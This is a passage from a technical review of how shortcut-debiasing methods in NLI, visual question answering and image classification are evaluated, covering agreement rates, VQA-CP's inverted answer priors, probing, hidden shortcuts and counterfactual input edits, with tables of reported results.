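If this reading is right, ρ is the gap on another scale whenever both use the same biased model, so the two measures are not independent evidence. Like the agreement rate, ρ can fall simply because the main model makes more random errors. Suppose the sub-model is 67% accurate, and the main model is right on 95.6% of the bias-aligned examples and 81% of the bias-conflicting ones. If a random fifth of the main model's correct answers became wrong, ρ would fall from about 0.24 to about 0.12. ρ reaches zero when the main model is equally accurate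 on both groups, which can happen either because it improves on the bias-conflicting examples or because it gets worse on the bias-aligned ones.

Asael and colleagues have a reasonable case for measuring bias separately from accuracy. A model that does well on the hard set but much better on the standard test set must still be using some of the bias, while a less accurate model that scores the same on both probably isn't. They accept that accuracy on unbiased data is enough for some applications, but argue that others need the bias removed completely. Their definition of bias covers, for example, a model that predicts an outcome from someone's race or gender, and one might well accept lower accuracy to stop it from using that characteristic. But a low ρ would then show only that the model had stopped using it, not that it did the task better.

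### What the unbiased model lost

The table gives their SNLI results for BART-based models. The accuracy on bias-aligned examples is calculated from the other two accuracies, taking the hard set to be 33% of the test set.

| Model | Standard test | Hard set | Bias-aligned examples | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.78% | 81.04% | 95.6% | 0.271 |
| Generative, uniform prior | 70.80% | 73.16% | 69.6% | −0.025 |
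| Generative, hypothesis-only prior | 84.36% | 67.22% | 92.8% | not reported |
| Generative, fine-tuned | 86.30% | 82.20% | 88.3% | 0.09 |

With the uniform prior, the generative model's ρ falls from 0.271 to −0.025, but its accuracy also falls, by about 26 points on the bias-aligned examples and eight on the bias-conflicting ones. It therefore does worse even where the shortcut misleads. A model that guesses labels uniformly at random has a similar ρ of −0.018, so a value near zero doesn't show that debiasing succeeded. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) describes the same problem for adversarial training. If the penalty for bias is too strong, a coin flip would satisfy the bias constraint, but its predictions would be useless.

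Asael and colleagues don't report agreement rates, but the accuracies they report limit what those rates could be. The ordinary classifier must agree with the hypothesis-only classifier that defined the hard set on at least 64.0% of the examples, and the generative model can agree with that classifier on at most 55.5%. Agreement therefore fell by at least 8.5 points. Chance agreement, which depends only on the accuracies, fell from about 62% to 52%, so lost accuracy could explain a large drop without any change in how the model uses the hypothesis.

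In this case the model probably does use the hypothesis differently. The second and third rows of the table use the same trained generator and differ only in the prior. Replacing the hypothesis-only prior with a uniform one lowers accuracy on the standard test by 13.6 points but raises it on the hard set by 5.9, as removing a shortcut should. The remaining losses come from the generator, which is a weaker classifier than the ordinary model with either prior.

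The generator is weak because scoring a premise requires it to predict every word, including the color of someone's shirt, and most of those words have little to do with the label. In a version of SNLI where people highlighted the words that explain each label, they highlighted less than 21% of the premise words on average. When Asael and colleagues had the generator write premises, it often produced nearly the same sentence for different labels. For the hypothesis "the woman is very happy", it wrote that a woman was smiling whether the label was entailment, neutral or contradiction.

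Fine-tuning reduces this problem. Asael and colleagues put a fixed hypothesis-only prior back into the formula and trained the generator to predict the correct label, then switched to a uniform prior for testing. This is close to product of experts, because the generator trains with a biased sub-model and works without it at test time. The fine-tuned model is 1.2 points more accurate than the ordinary classifier on the hard set, and ρ is 0.09 instead of 0.27. It also loses about seven points on the bias-aligned examples, so the improvement is small, but accuracy has not collapsed overall.

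The same fine-tuning gave worse results elsewhere. On MultiNLI, ρ fell from 0.22 to 0.07, but hard-set accuracy also fell, from 78.84% to 76.45%. In the word overlap experiment, ρ fell from 0.171 to 0.106 and hard-set accuracy fell from 79.72% to 74.98%. An evaluator who saw only the correlations would count all three results as successes.

The purely generative model does have an advantage when the shortcut is strong enough. Asael and colleagues planted label tokens in the MultiNLI hypotheses. As the tokens became more reliable in training, the ordinary classifier became less accurate on hard examples without them. The generative model's accuracy hardly changed, and it was the more accurate of the two at the highest levels of bias.

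### A test set that rewards the opposite answer

In visual question answering, VQA-CP (CP stands for "changing priors") is the standard test of whether a model relies on the question instead of the image. It was built from an existing dataset, VQA v2, by sorting the questions into 65 types according to their first few words, grouping the examples by question type and answer, and assigning the groups at random to training or test. An answer that is common for a question type in training is therefore usually rare for it in the test set. A model that has learned to answer "no" to questions of some type will do badly if most of the test answers for that type are "yes".

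Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, point out that the two distributions are roughly the inverse of each other, and that models can exploit this. They built three deliberately simple methods to show how:

- **Inverted random guessing** counts how often each answer occurs for each question type in training, then samples answers in proportion to one divided by that count. It never receives the image.
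- **Masking the top answer** uses an ordinary trained model but always rejects its first choice and gives the second.
- **The random-image regularizer** pairs each training question with an unrelated image and penalizes the model for giving the correct answer a high probability. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The table shows their accuracies for different kinds of question. The in-domain column uses 8,000 examples held out from the training data, where the usual answers are still common.

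| Method | Yes/no, test | Number, test | Other, test | All, test | All, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 38.82% | 64.73% |
| Inverted random guessing | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 31.81% | 24.35% |
| Top answer masked | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 40.61% | 30.90% |
| Random images, λ = 5 | 75.06% | 24.30% | 45.99% | 51.15% | 59.28% |
| Random images, λ = 12 | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 55.37% | 54.24% |

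Inverted random guessing, which doesn't use the image, beat every published method that Teney and colleagues compared on yes/no and number questions. It fails on the other questions because they have too many possible answers.

A simple calculation shows why disagreement raises accuracy here. Suppose that for some question type, 80% of the training answers are "no" and 80% of the test answers are "yes". A question-only model always answers "no" and gets 20% of the test questions right. Now take a main model that ignores the image and disagrees with the question-only model on a share d of the questions, chosen at random. Its expected test accuracy is

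0.20 (1 − d) + 0.80 d = 0.20 + 0.60 d

Each extra point of disagreement with the question-only model adds 0.6 points of accuracy. Inverted random guessing would answer "yes" 80% of the time, so it would score 68%. On an ordinary test set, where the question-only model is usually right, the same behavior would lower accuracy. Checking whether accuracy fell along with agreement would therefore reveal the problem on an ordinary test set but not on VQA-CP, where accuracy rises as agreement falls.

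The random-image regularizer can teach a model a reversed bias. When the image is unrelated to the question, the model can only use the question to predict the correct answer, so the penalty lowers the probability of whichever answer the question makes likely and raises that of the others. If the model tends to answer "no", a mild penalty might only weaken that tendency, but a strong one can make the model tend to answer "yes", which it could learn to do from the question alone.

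Teney and colleagues do not report agreement with a question-only model, so we can only infer that it fell as these test scores rose. For inverted random guessing, this follows almost directly from the method, which favors answers a question-only model would rarely give. For the regularizer, the inference rests on where accuracy rose and fell. With λ = 12, yes/no accuracy rose by 41 points on the test set and fell by 15 points in-domain, from 79.45% to 64.22%. Accuracy on the other questions, which are hard to guess, was almost unchanged on the test set and fell by five points in-domain.

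Some of the milder results could be real improvements. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested only on the other questions, a λ of 4 raised test accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% and lowered in-domain accuracy from 59.14% to 56.89%. They see such a small in-domain loss as a sign of better generalization. A model that relied less on the question would lose a little accuracy where the question helps, but so would a model with a slight reversed bias, and a two-point gain in test accuracy doesn't show which kind of model this is.

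Two common practices make the problem harder to notice. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers choose their settings on the test set, which favors whatever strength of debiasing best fits the inverted answers. They also usually retrain the model on VQA v2 to check in-domain performance, but its answers are more balanced, so the method has less bias to reverse. With λ = 12, in-domain accuracy drops by 10.5 points for the model trained on VQA-CP and by 2.7 points after retraining on VQA v2. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data and concentrating on questions in the "other" category.

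### Similar gains from irrelevant image regions

Some debiasing methods try to make a model use the image by training it to be more sensitive to regions that people have marked as relevant. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested two of them, HINT and SCR. Both raised accuracy on VQA-CP by eight or nine points. Shrestha and colleagues then repeated the training using irrelevant or random regions instead.

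| Regions used in training | HINT, test | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The gains are the same whichever image regions the model learns to use, so better use of the image can't be the main cause. Shrestha and colleagues tried a cruder method that did nearly as well, reaching 48.9%. They kept the usual loss but also trained the model to give every possible answer a score of zero on a fixed 1% of the training examples.

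Almost all of the improvement came from yes/no questions. With relevant regions, HINT raised accuracy on them from 41.1% to 65.2%, but accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 13.8% on number questions and from 47.2% to 47.5% on other questions. Shrestha and colleagues explain that "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test set, so anything that weakens the tendency to answer "no" raises test accuracy. Accuracy on the training data fell by 6 to 14 points across the methods, which supports their view that the models had partly forgotten what they learned about common answers.

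Losing a bias is different from reversing it. A model that no longer has the habit of answering "no" can base its answer on the image, which is an improvement even if its ability to read images has not changed. If the habit is reversed, the model answers "yes" when nothing in the image supports that answer. Both changes raise accuracy on VQA-CP, and Shrestha and colleagues' results don't distinguish between them. Their measure of overlap between models doesn't either, because it measures whether models get the same questions right or wrong, and it compares the debiased models with each other and with the ordinary model, not with a question-only model.

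VQA-CP is still widely used. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) calls its two versions the main benchmarks for studying bias in VQA. Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, also use it, but they try to avoid what they call over-debiasing. In one of their examples, the correct answer is "cat", but the cat is hard to see and the main model has low confidence in its prediction. Strong debiasing against a question-only model then ranks "cat" below "dog", turning a correct answer into a wrong one. Their solution is a sub-model that also uses the main model's prediction, so the debiasing is weaker in such cases. They still report worse performance on VQA v2.

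Corrections can also go too far in language models. *Self-Debias* (2026) found that generic prompts to correct a whole response disrupted the model's reasoning, and that performance fell well below the uncorrected model's.

### Signs of each failure

Lost accuracy and a reversed bias affect the counts differently. The hypothetical models below do a task with two labels. The sub-model is right on 70% of the ordinary test set and exactly half of the balanced set, so the shortcut is uninformative on the balanced set.

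| Main model | Bias-aligned accuracy | Bias-conflicting accuracy | Agreement, ordinary set | Chance agreement, ordinary set | Accuracy, balanced set | Agreement, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 95% | 70% | 75.5% | 65.0% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| Less reliance | 92% | 86% | 68.6% | 66.1% | 89.0% | 53.0% |
| Lost accuracy | 75% | 70% | 61.5% | 59.4% | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Reversed bias | 70% | 90% | 52.0% | 60.4% | 80.0% | 40.0% |

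Agreement on the ordinary set falls in all three debiased models, and it falls least in the only one that improved. Lower accuracy on the bias-aligned examples is the first warning, but it doesn't distinguish the two failures, and successful methods usually lower it slightly too. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), for example, rebalancing the training data of an image classifier raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the majority groups lost only one or two points. This was one training run on one dataset, but a successful method should produce a large gain and a small loss like this. When accuracy falls a lot on the bias-aligned examples and is flat or lower on the bias-conflicting ones, as with the generative model on SNLI, the main model has mostly lost ability.

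Agreement clearly below chance is the best sign of a reversed bias. A model that just makes more errors moves toward chance agreement, and it should not fall far below chance unless it uses the shortcut to choose a different answer. The comparison with chance matters most on a test set like VQA-CP. In the yes/no example, inverted random guessing and a perfect model both agree with the question-only model on 20% of the questions. But chance agreement is about 39% for the guesser, which is 68% accurate, and 20% for the perfect model, so only the guesser is below chance.

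Both failures are easier to recognize on a balanced test set, where the shortcut doesn't predict the label. With two labels, a model that ignores the shortcut agrees with the sub-model on half of this set, however accurate it is. In the table, the model with the reversed bias agrees on only 40%. The model that lost accuracy is closest to 50%, so it would look like the best of the four if judged by agreement alone, but its accuracy is ten points lower than before debiasing.

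Asael and colleagues' word overlap experiment is a real example. Their generative model had a ρ of −0.043 with an overlap-only model, so it was unbiased by that measure. On HANS, where the overlap shortcut and random guessing would both score 50%, it scored between 50.7% and 57.7% on the three types of example, while the ordinary classifier scored between 55.5% and 80.7%. They suspect that HANS was unusually hard for the generative model because its training inputs had most of their words masked and the HANS inputs had almost none. Whatever the reason, the model had stopped using the shortcut but had no useful alternative for judging these sentences.

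Varying the strength of the debiasing also helps. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy* (2026) does this for language models, changing their internal activations by different amounts and comparing the bias removed with the correct answers lost. An evaluator can do the same with λ or the power in a reweighting formula. If agreement keeps falling below chance as the strength increases, the stronger settings are reversing the bias, so the setting with the lowest agreement is the wrong choice.

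## Drops that leave the bias encoded or move reliance to another shortcut

A debiased model can keep its accuracy and show no sign of reversed bias, yet have improved less than its agreement rate suggests. It may retain information about the shortcut that later training can exploit, or it may have switched to another shortcut that the sub-model can't use. Different measures of reliance can also give conflicting results on whether debiasing worked.

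### Reading the shortcut from the model's representations

Most of BERT's layers turn a sentence pair into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a small final layer turns the representation into label probabilities. An agreement rate depends only on the resulting predictions, so researchers use probing to examine the representation. They freeze the trained model, collect its representations of many examples, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of each input from its representation. If the probe can predict which hypotheses contain a negation word, the representation must contain that information.

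Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, probed models trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, a fact verification dataset. Their probes predicted whether a hypothesis or claim contained one of 27 negation words. For SNLI and MultiNLI, other probes predicted whether every hypothesis word occurred in the premise and whether the hypothesis was a subsequence of the premise. Half of the examples in each probing dataset had the property being probed, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

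A probe's accuracy doesn't show how much training it needed to find the information. So Mendelson and Belinkov also used minimum description length, which measures how many bits it takes to transmit the correct answers to someone who already has the representations. They train the probe on the first 2% of the examples and use its predictions to encode the answers for the next 1%, then retrain it on the first 3% and continue in growing steps through the rest of the data. If the probe gives the correct answer probability p, encoding that answer takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9 and 1 bit at 0.5. If the property is easy to read from the representations, the probe learns it early and the total number of bits stays low.

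The reported measure is compression, the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the number needed with one. The MultiNLI overlap probe had 18,542 training examples, so encoding their answers without a probe takes 18,542 bits, at one bit each. A compression of 3.2 reduces this to about 5,800 bits, and a compression of 4.8 to about 3,900.

The debiasing methods included product of experts and a form of reweighting. A third method, confidence regularization, trains an ordinary model, makes its predictions less confident on examples that are easy for the sub-model, and then trains a new model to reproduce the adjusted predictions. The table shows some of the MultiNLI results, averaged over five training runs. HANS accuracy is measured only on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

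| Model | Overlap, compression | Overlap, HANS accuracy | Subsequence, compression | Subsequence, HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT, no NLI training | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Trained without debiasing | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, very small BERT as sub-model | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Reweighting, very small BERT as sub-model | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |

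All the debiased MultiNLI models did better on HANS, but the probe could also extract the shortcut more easily from each of them, as measured by compression. Stronger reweighting increased compression further. General improvements in the representation don't seem to explain this, because compression barely changed for most of the nine linguistic properties tested, such as verb tense.

The pattern was weaker elsewhere. On SNLI, confidence regularization and one form of reweighting improved HANS accuracy without making overlap easier to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated each model's gain in robustness with its gain in compression across the datasets and shortcuts. Six of the seven correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and one was −0.26, but each covers only six to eight models and none would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence that debiasing often makes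 the shortcut easier to extract is stronger than the evidence that the most robust models encode it most.

Mendelson and Belinkov don't establish why this happens. A model may have to recognize overlap to stop treating it as evidence of entailment, especially if training pushes the model away from the sub-model's answer.

### When encoded bias matters

A model can encode a feature without relying on it. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, make this point about probing and study predictions instead. A good NLI model has to encode negation, since "The man is asleep" and "The man is not asleep" need different labels. Mendelson and Belinkov agree that making a feature easier to extract isn't necessarily bad. So if agreement with a hypothesis-only model falls but a probe still finds negation, the model may well have stopped treating "not" as a sign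 of contradiction.

The encoded information matters more if someone trains the model again. For example, a team might fine-tune a debiased model on new data in which negation still predicts contradiction. If a simple probe can read negation from the representation, a new final layer can use it as a shortcut just as easily. An evaluator could test this, though Mendelson and Belinkov didn't, by freezing the representation, retraining only the final layer on ordinary data, and computing the agreement rate again. If the rate returns to its old level, the original drop depended on the discarded final layer and may not last when the model is reused.

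Encoded bias also matters when other people receive the representations. Mendelson and Belinkov mention social bias, where earlier research found that debiased word vectors could still contain the information that debiasing was meant to remove. If that information is someone's gender, for example, another system could use it even if the original classifier's predictions don't depend on it.

### Switching to a hidden shortcut

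Ravichander and colleagues studied a different failure by building six datasets with two known shortcuts each. They debiased BERT against one shortcut and treated the other as unknown. Each dataset has two labels and one of the following tasks:

- decide whether the first number in one sequence is greater than the first number in another;
- compare the sums of the first five numbers in each sequence;
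- decide whether the sum of the first five numbers in either sequence is divisible by 7, 11 or 13;
- distinguish synonyms from antonyms in a pair of sentences;
- check a statement containing "and" and "or" against a list of people;
- work out which person a pronoun refers to, using common sense.

The targeted shortcut was always a token or word associated with a label. In the number tasks, the symbol 1 marked one label and 2 marked the other. The hidden shortcut depended on whether parts of the two inputs matched. For example, the last numbers of the two sequences matched for one label, while the second-to-last numbers matched for the other. In the synonym task, each sentence could begin with "What we think" or "What we believe", and matching openings indicated entailment.

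Ravichander and colleagues measured how often a model predicted the label a shortcut pointed to when the shortcut was unrelated to the correct label. This is a bias agreement rate with a fixed rule, so a score near 50% means little or no reliance on the shortcut and 100% means complete reliance. The results below are averages over five runs, and the accuracies come from test examples without either shortcut.

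| Task | Targeted shortcut, before and after product of experts | Hidden, before | Hidden, reweighting | Hidden, product of experts | Hidden, confidence regularization | Accuracy, before and after product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 98.6% → 50.2% | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Sums | 97.8% → 49.9% | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% | 83.0% → 80.8% |
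| Divisibility | 97.9% → 50.2% | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 76.0% | 49.9% → 50.0% |
| Synonyms | 90.2% → 49.5% | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 82.5% | 67.6% → 70.1% |
| Logic | 84.7% → 49.5% | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% | 100% → 93.8% |
| Pronouns | 92.4% → 47.7% | 72.7% | 100% | 100% | 65.2% | 50.2% → 50.6% |

Product of experts worked almost perfectly against the targeted shortcut, but reliance on the hidden shortcut rose in all six tasks, as it did with reweighting. Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase as consistent, though with confidence regularization it occurred in only three tasks. Confidence regularization also removed less of the targeted bias in some cases, leaving agreement at 68.3% on the pronoun task.

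On the divisibility and pronoun tasks, models debiased with reweighting or product of experts followed the hidden shortcut almost every time. BERT hadn't learned either task, so it had few other features to rely on. But models sometimes followed the hidden shortcut even when they could do the task. After reweighting, BERT was 99.7% accurate on logic examples without shortcuts, but followed the hidden shortcut 90.4% of the time when it was present.

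The agreement rate with the original sub-model can't detect a switch from the targeted shortcut to a hidden one. That sub-model uses only the targeted shortcut, and the hidden one varies independently of it in the test. A main model that always follows the hidden shortcut therefore agrees with the sub-model about half the time, as a perfect model would. Its accuracy could also stay high on an ordinary test set where the hidden shortcut still predicts the label. This differs from the blind spots of partial-input models, because an evaluator who knew about the hidden shortcut could easily build a sub-model that uses it by supplying the right feature.

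Ravichander and colleagues then removed the hidden shortcut from the training data to see whether the models would learn the tasks instead. All three methods brought agreement with the targeted shortcut close to 50% on most tasks, but accuracy stayed at about 50% on divisibility and ranged from 50.0% to 52.8% on pronouns. The divisibility labels were so hard to learn that transmitting them for the 16,417 test examples took 16,426 bits, about one bit per label. Accuracy improved clearly only on the first-number task, where reweighting and product of experts each raised it from 86.7% to about 95%, while confidence regularization lowered it to 79.6%.

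The sharp switches come from datasets with strong, artificial shortcuts, and the pronoun task had only 2,080 training examples. Natural shortcuts may overlap more and have weaker effects. Still, DeBERTa-large, a newer and larger language model, behaved similarly on the three language tasks, so the result doesn't depend entirely on BERT.

### Several shortcuts in images

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) also found this problem in image classifiers. Reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others, both on the paper's UrbanCars dataset and on the much larger ImageNet. UrbanCars has 8,000 training images, and the task is to recognize a car's body type. The background and another object in the image serve as shortcuts. The two body types are equally common in training, so a model gains nothing by favoring one.

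It is unclear when this will happen. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls the lack of a theory a gap in the field. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing reliance on several shortcuts, suggests that a weak shortcut may sometimes reduce a model's reliance on a strong one, but leaves this interaction to future work. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists the same question as an open problem for large language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

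Researchers may avoid this switch by targeting all the shortcuts they know about. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) propose a method for this, GMBM, in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*. They train a separate network to recognize each shortcut and add its output to the main model's representation. They then discard these networks and fine-tune the main model with a penalty for moving its representation toward the shortcuts.

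In one test, the color of a handwritten digit and the color of its background both usually predicted the digit in training. At the strongest bias level, accuracy on an unbiased test set was 25.5% without debiasing, 69.5% with an earlier method called BAdd, and 74.6% with GMBM. Dwivedi and colleagues also trained models to predict gender from photographs in which lipstick or heavy makeup could serve as a shortcut. Accuracy on the bias-conflicting images rose from 89.1% to 94.5% for lipstick and from 84.7% to 92.0% for makeup. These gains make it unlikely that the models simply swapped one shortcut for the other. But GMBM needs labels for every targeted shortcut during training, so it does not directly protect against unlabeled shortcuts.

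The same experiment shows how much the choice of measure can matter. BAdd also improved bias-conflicting accuracy, to 93.0% for lipstick and 91.0% for makeup, but its bias amplification score worsened from 0.37 to 1.39. For images with a given attribute, this score compares the proportions of men and women a model predicts with the true proportions. If a model mistakes five men for women and five women for men, the mistakes cancel out, even if it made all ten by following a shortcut. A model with fewer errors can therefore score worse if most of them go in one direction.

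### When prediction bias and outside tests disagree

*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024) compared debiased question-answering models by their reliance on particular shortcuts and their accuracy on other datasets. The models found answers to questions in SQuAD passages. One suspected shortcut was to choose an answer close to words from the question. *Think Twice* measured the distance between the correct answer and the nearest question word, split the test questions at a distance of seven words, and compared accuracy on the two groups.

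They call the resulting measure prediction bias. It uses 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group to estimate a range for the accuracy of each group, and then takes

prediction bias = max(0, lower end for the better group − upper end for the worse group)

If the ranges are 80% to 84% and 68% to 72%, the prediction bias is 8 points, the gap between their nearest ends. Using the nearest ends makes the measure conservative about small differences. It resembles the earlier difference between E and H, but it defines the groups by a feature of the question, so it doesn't need a sub-model's answers.

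A difference between groups can also have a legitimate cause. For example, even people find long answers harder to mark precisely. SQuAD has answers from three human annotators, so Mikula and colleagues computed prediction bias for the annotators against one another and used the lowest value as a human reference. The table compares this reference with undebiased BERT and three debiasing methods. Each debiased model's value comes from debiasing against the shortcut in that row.

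| Suspected shortcut | Humans | No debiasing | Resampling | Learned-mixin | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 13.6 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| Distance from question words | 0.3 | 8.6 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Similarity of question and answer | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Number of matching names or places | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Words shared by question and passage | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
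| Position of the question's subject | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

Resampling repeats examples from the smaller group until the groups are equal in size. Learned-mixin is a version of product of experts that learns how much weight to give the sub-model.

BERT's prediction bias for answer length was slightly below the human level before any debiasing, so there was no clear bias to remove. Learned-mixin still reduced the score to 0.9. Accuracy on the harder, longer answers rose by only 1.4 points, so most of the reduction must have come from lower accuracy on short answers. The model's F1 score on another dataset, Natural Questions, fell by 19.7 points. For distance from question words, the human reference is only 0.3, so BERT's 8.6 is much better evidence of a shortcut.

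Confidence regularization was supposed to reduce that bias but increased it from 8.6 to 9.7. Yet the model's average F1 score on three other question-answering datasets rose by 2.8 points, with a gain of 7.5 points on Natural Questions. When Mikula and colleagues targeted words shared by the question and passage, prediction bias also rose, from 1.0 to 1.9, while the average score on the other datasets rose by 1.5 points.

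These increases in bias are small, and each result comes from a single training run, so they don't prove that confidence regularization strengthened the shortcuts. But since bias didn't fall, the gains on other datasets are hard to attribute to debiasing. Averaged over all six shortcuts, learned-mixin had the lowest prediction bias of the three methods but lost 5.3 points on the other datasets, while confidence regularization had the highest bias and gained 2.3 points.

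The other datasets may contain some of the same shortcuts, and using a shared shortcut can still raise the score. To check this, Mikula and colleagues trained a larger model, RoBERTa-large, on each of the other datasets and tested it on SQuAD. The model trained on TriviaQA had a prediction bias of 5.2 for distance from question words, close to the 4.8 of the model trained on SQuAD. The TriviaQA model was much less accurate on SQuAD, which complicates the comparison, but the result suggests that a dataset new to a model can still contain the shortcuts the model uses.

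When learned-mixin targeted the similarity of question and answer, prediction bias for that shortcut fell from 2.6 to zero, but bias rose by 3.0 points for answer length and 2.2 points for distance from question words. Measuring only the targeted shortcut would have missed both increases.

### Computing agreement with several sub-models

Using several sub-models, as recommended earlier for reducing blind spots, can also reveal when a main model has exchanged one shortcut for another, if each sub-model uses a different shortcut. In an invented NLI task with two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and 1,000 test examples, a hypothesis-only model and a word overlap model are each right on 700 examples. The table shows how many examples a main model gets right before debiasing against the hypothesis-only model, and two possible results of that debiasing.

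| | Before debiasing | Switch to overlap | Less reliance on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sub-models right, 500 examples | 490 | 492 | 485 |
| Only hypothesis-only model right, 200 examples | 180 | 142 | 178 |
| Only overlap model right, 200 examples | 140 | 184 | 180 |
| Both sub-models wrong, 100 examples | 60 | 56 | 85 |
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 87.4% | 92.8% |
| Agreement with hypothesis-only model | 77.0% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
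| Agreement with overlap model | 69.0% | 77.8% | 70.2% |
| Chance agreement with either | 64.8% | 65.0% | 67.1% |

Agreement with the hypothesis-only model falls by more than seven points in both cases. In the first, accuracy also rises slightly, and accuracy on the examples the hypothesis-only model gets wrong rises from 66.7% to 80.0%, so even the separate counts recommended earlier would suggest successful debiasing. The model does rely less on the hypothesis, but its agreement with the overlap model rises by 8.8 points, and its accuracy on the examples the overlap model gets wrong falls from 80.0% to 66.0%.

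Agreement with the overlap model also rises in the last column, by 1.2 points, but this doesn't indicate greater reliance. The main model has become more accurate, which raises chance agreement by 2.3 points, so agreement above chance has fallen. The evaluator should therefore report chance agreement and the separate accuracies for every sub-model alongside the agreement rates.

The sub-models need to differ in their predictions as well as their inputs, because two that nearly always give the same answer can't reveal a switch from one shortcut to the other. In the example, they disagree on 400 test examples, where almost all the changes in the first case occur. A low-capacity model is a useful addition because nobody has to name its shortcuts in advance.

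The evaluator should choose the sub-models before looking at the debiasing results and report the agreement rates for all of them. Otherwise the evaluator can easily pick the rate that makes the debiasing look best. With many sub-models, one rate may also rise by chance, so the variation across training runs matters here too.

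## Testing reliance by editing the input

Using more sub-models makes agreement rates more informative, but the rates are still observational and don't show why two models gave the same answer. For example, given the premise "Two men are playing chess in a park" and the hypothesis "Nobody is outside", a careful model and one that reacts to the word "nobody" both answer contradiction.

Editing the input can separate them. Suppose the evaluator keeps the hypothesis and changes the premise to "The park is empty and everyone is indoors". This is an evidence edit, because it changes what the correct label depends on and leaves the shortcut in place. The correct label is now entailment, but a model that relies on "nobody" still answers contradiction. A shortcut edit does the opposite. The evaluator keeps the premise and rewords the hypothesis as "The park is empty", which is still a contradiction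 but no longer contains "nobody". A model that relied on that word may now change its answer. (Adding a suggested answer to a language model's prompt is also a shortcut edit.)

The flip rate is the share of answers that change after an edit. It should be high after evidence edits and close to zero after shortcut edits. The flip rate measures whether a model's answers depend on certain information, whereas a probe finds that information in the model's representations.

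In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) advise against deleting the premise to check whether the main model's answers stay the same, though this may seem simpler. The main model never saw an input without a premise in training, so its answers might reflect the unfamiliar format as much as its usual reasoning.

### New premises for the same hypotheses

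Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, used evidence edits to test whether a model trained on SNLI uses the premise. Their partial-input RoBERTa, which received only the hypothesis, scored 0.70, and the full-input version scored 0.91. The first score measures how much a model could achieve without the premise, not how the full-input model reaches its answers. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to teaching a person with examples that contain giveaways. Someone who sees only part of each example has to use the giveaways, but someone who sees all of it may still learn the task properly.

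They also used δ-SNLI, a dataset in which a third sentence, called the update, makes a hypothesis more or less likely. In one example, the premise is that a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, the hypothesis is that he is eating, and the update "He is browsing a menu" weakens the hypothesis. A model given only the update scored 0.65, and the full-input model scored 0.82.

Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 test examples each from SNLI and δ-SNLI. They chose examples that either the partial-input model or a simple word-counting classifier had labeled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain giveaways. In SNLI, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise to change the correct label. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise has the girl walking an ox through a green field. The new premise has her sitting on an ox in the Sahara, which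 changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment. In δ-SNLI, they rewrote the hypothesis and kept the premise and the update. One researcher wrote the edits, and the other labeled the results without seeing the old or the intended label. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for δ-SNLI.

The table gives the full-input model's accuracy on the edited SNLI examples, with 50 examples in each cell.

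| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 0.42 | – | 0.78 |
| Contradiction | 0.90 | 0.78 | – |

On δ-SNLI, accuracy was 0.75 for edits in one direction and 0.76 in the other. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer before and after every SNLI edit, so any answer that had been correct would become wrong. RoBERTa must therefore have used the premise on most of these examples.

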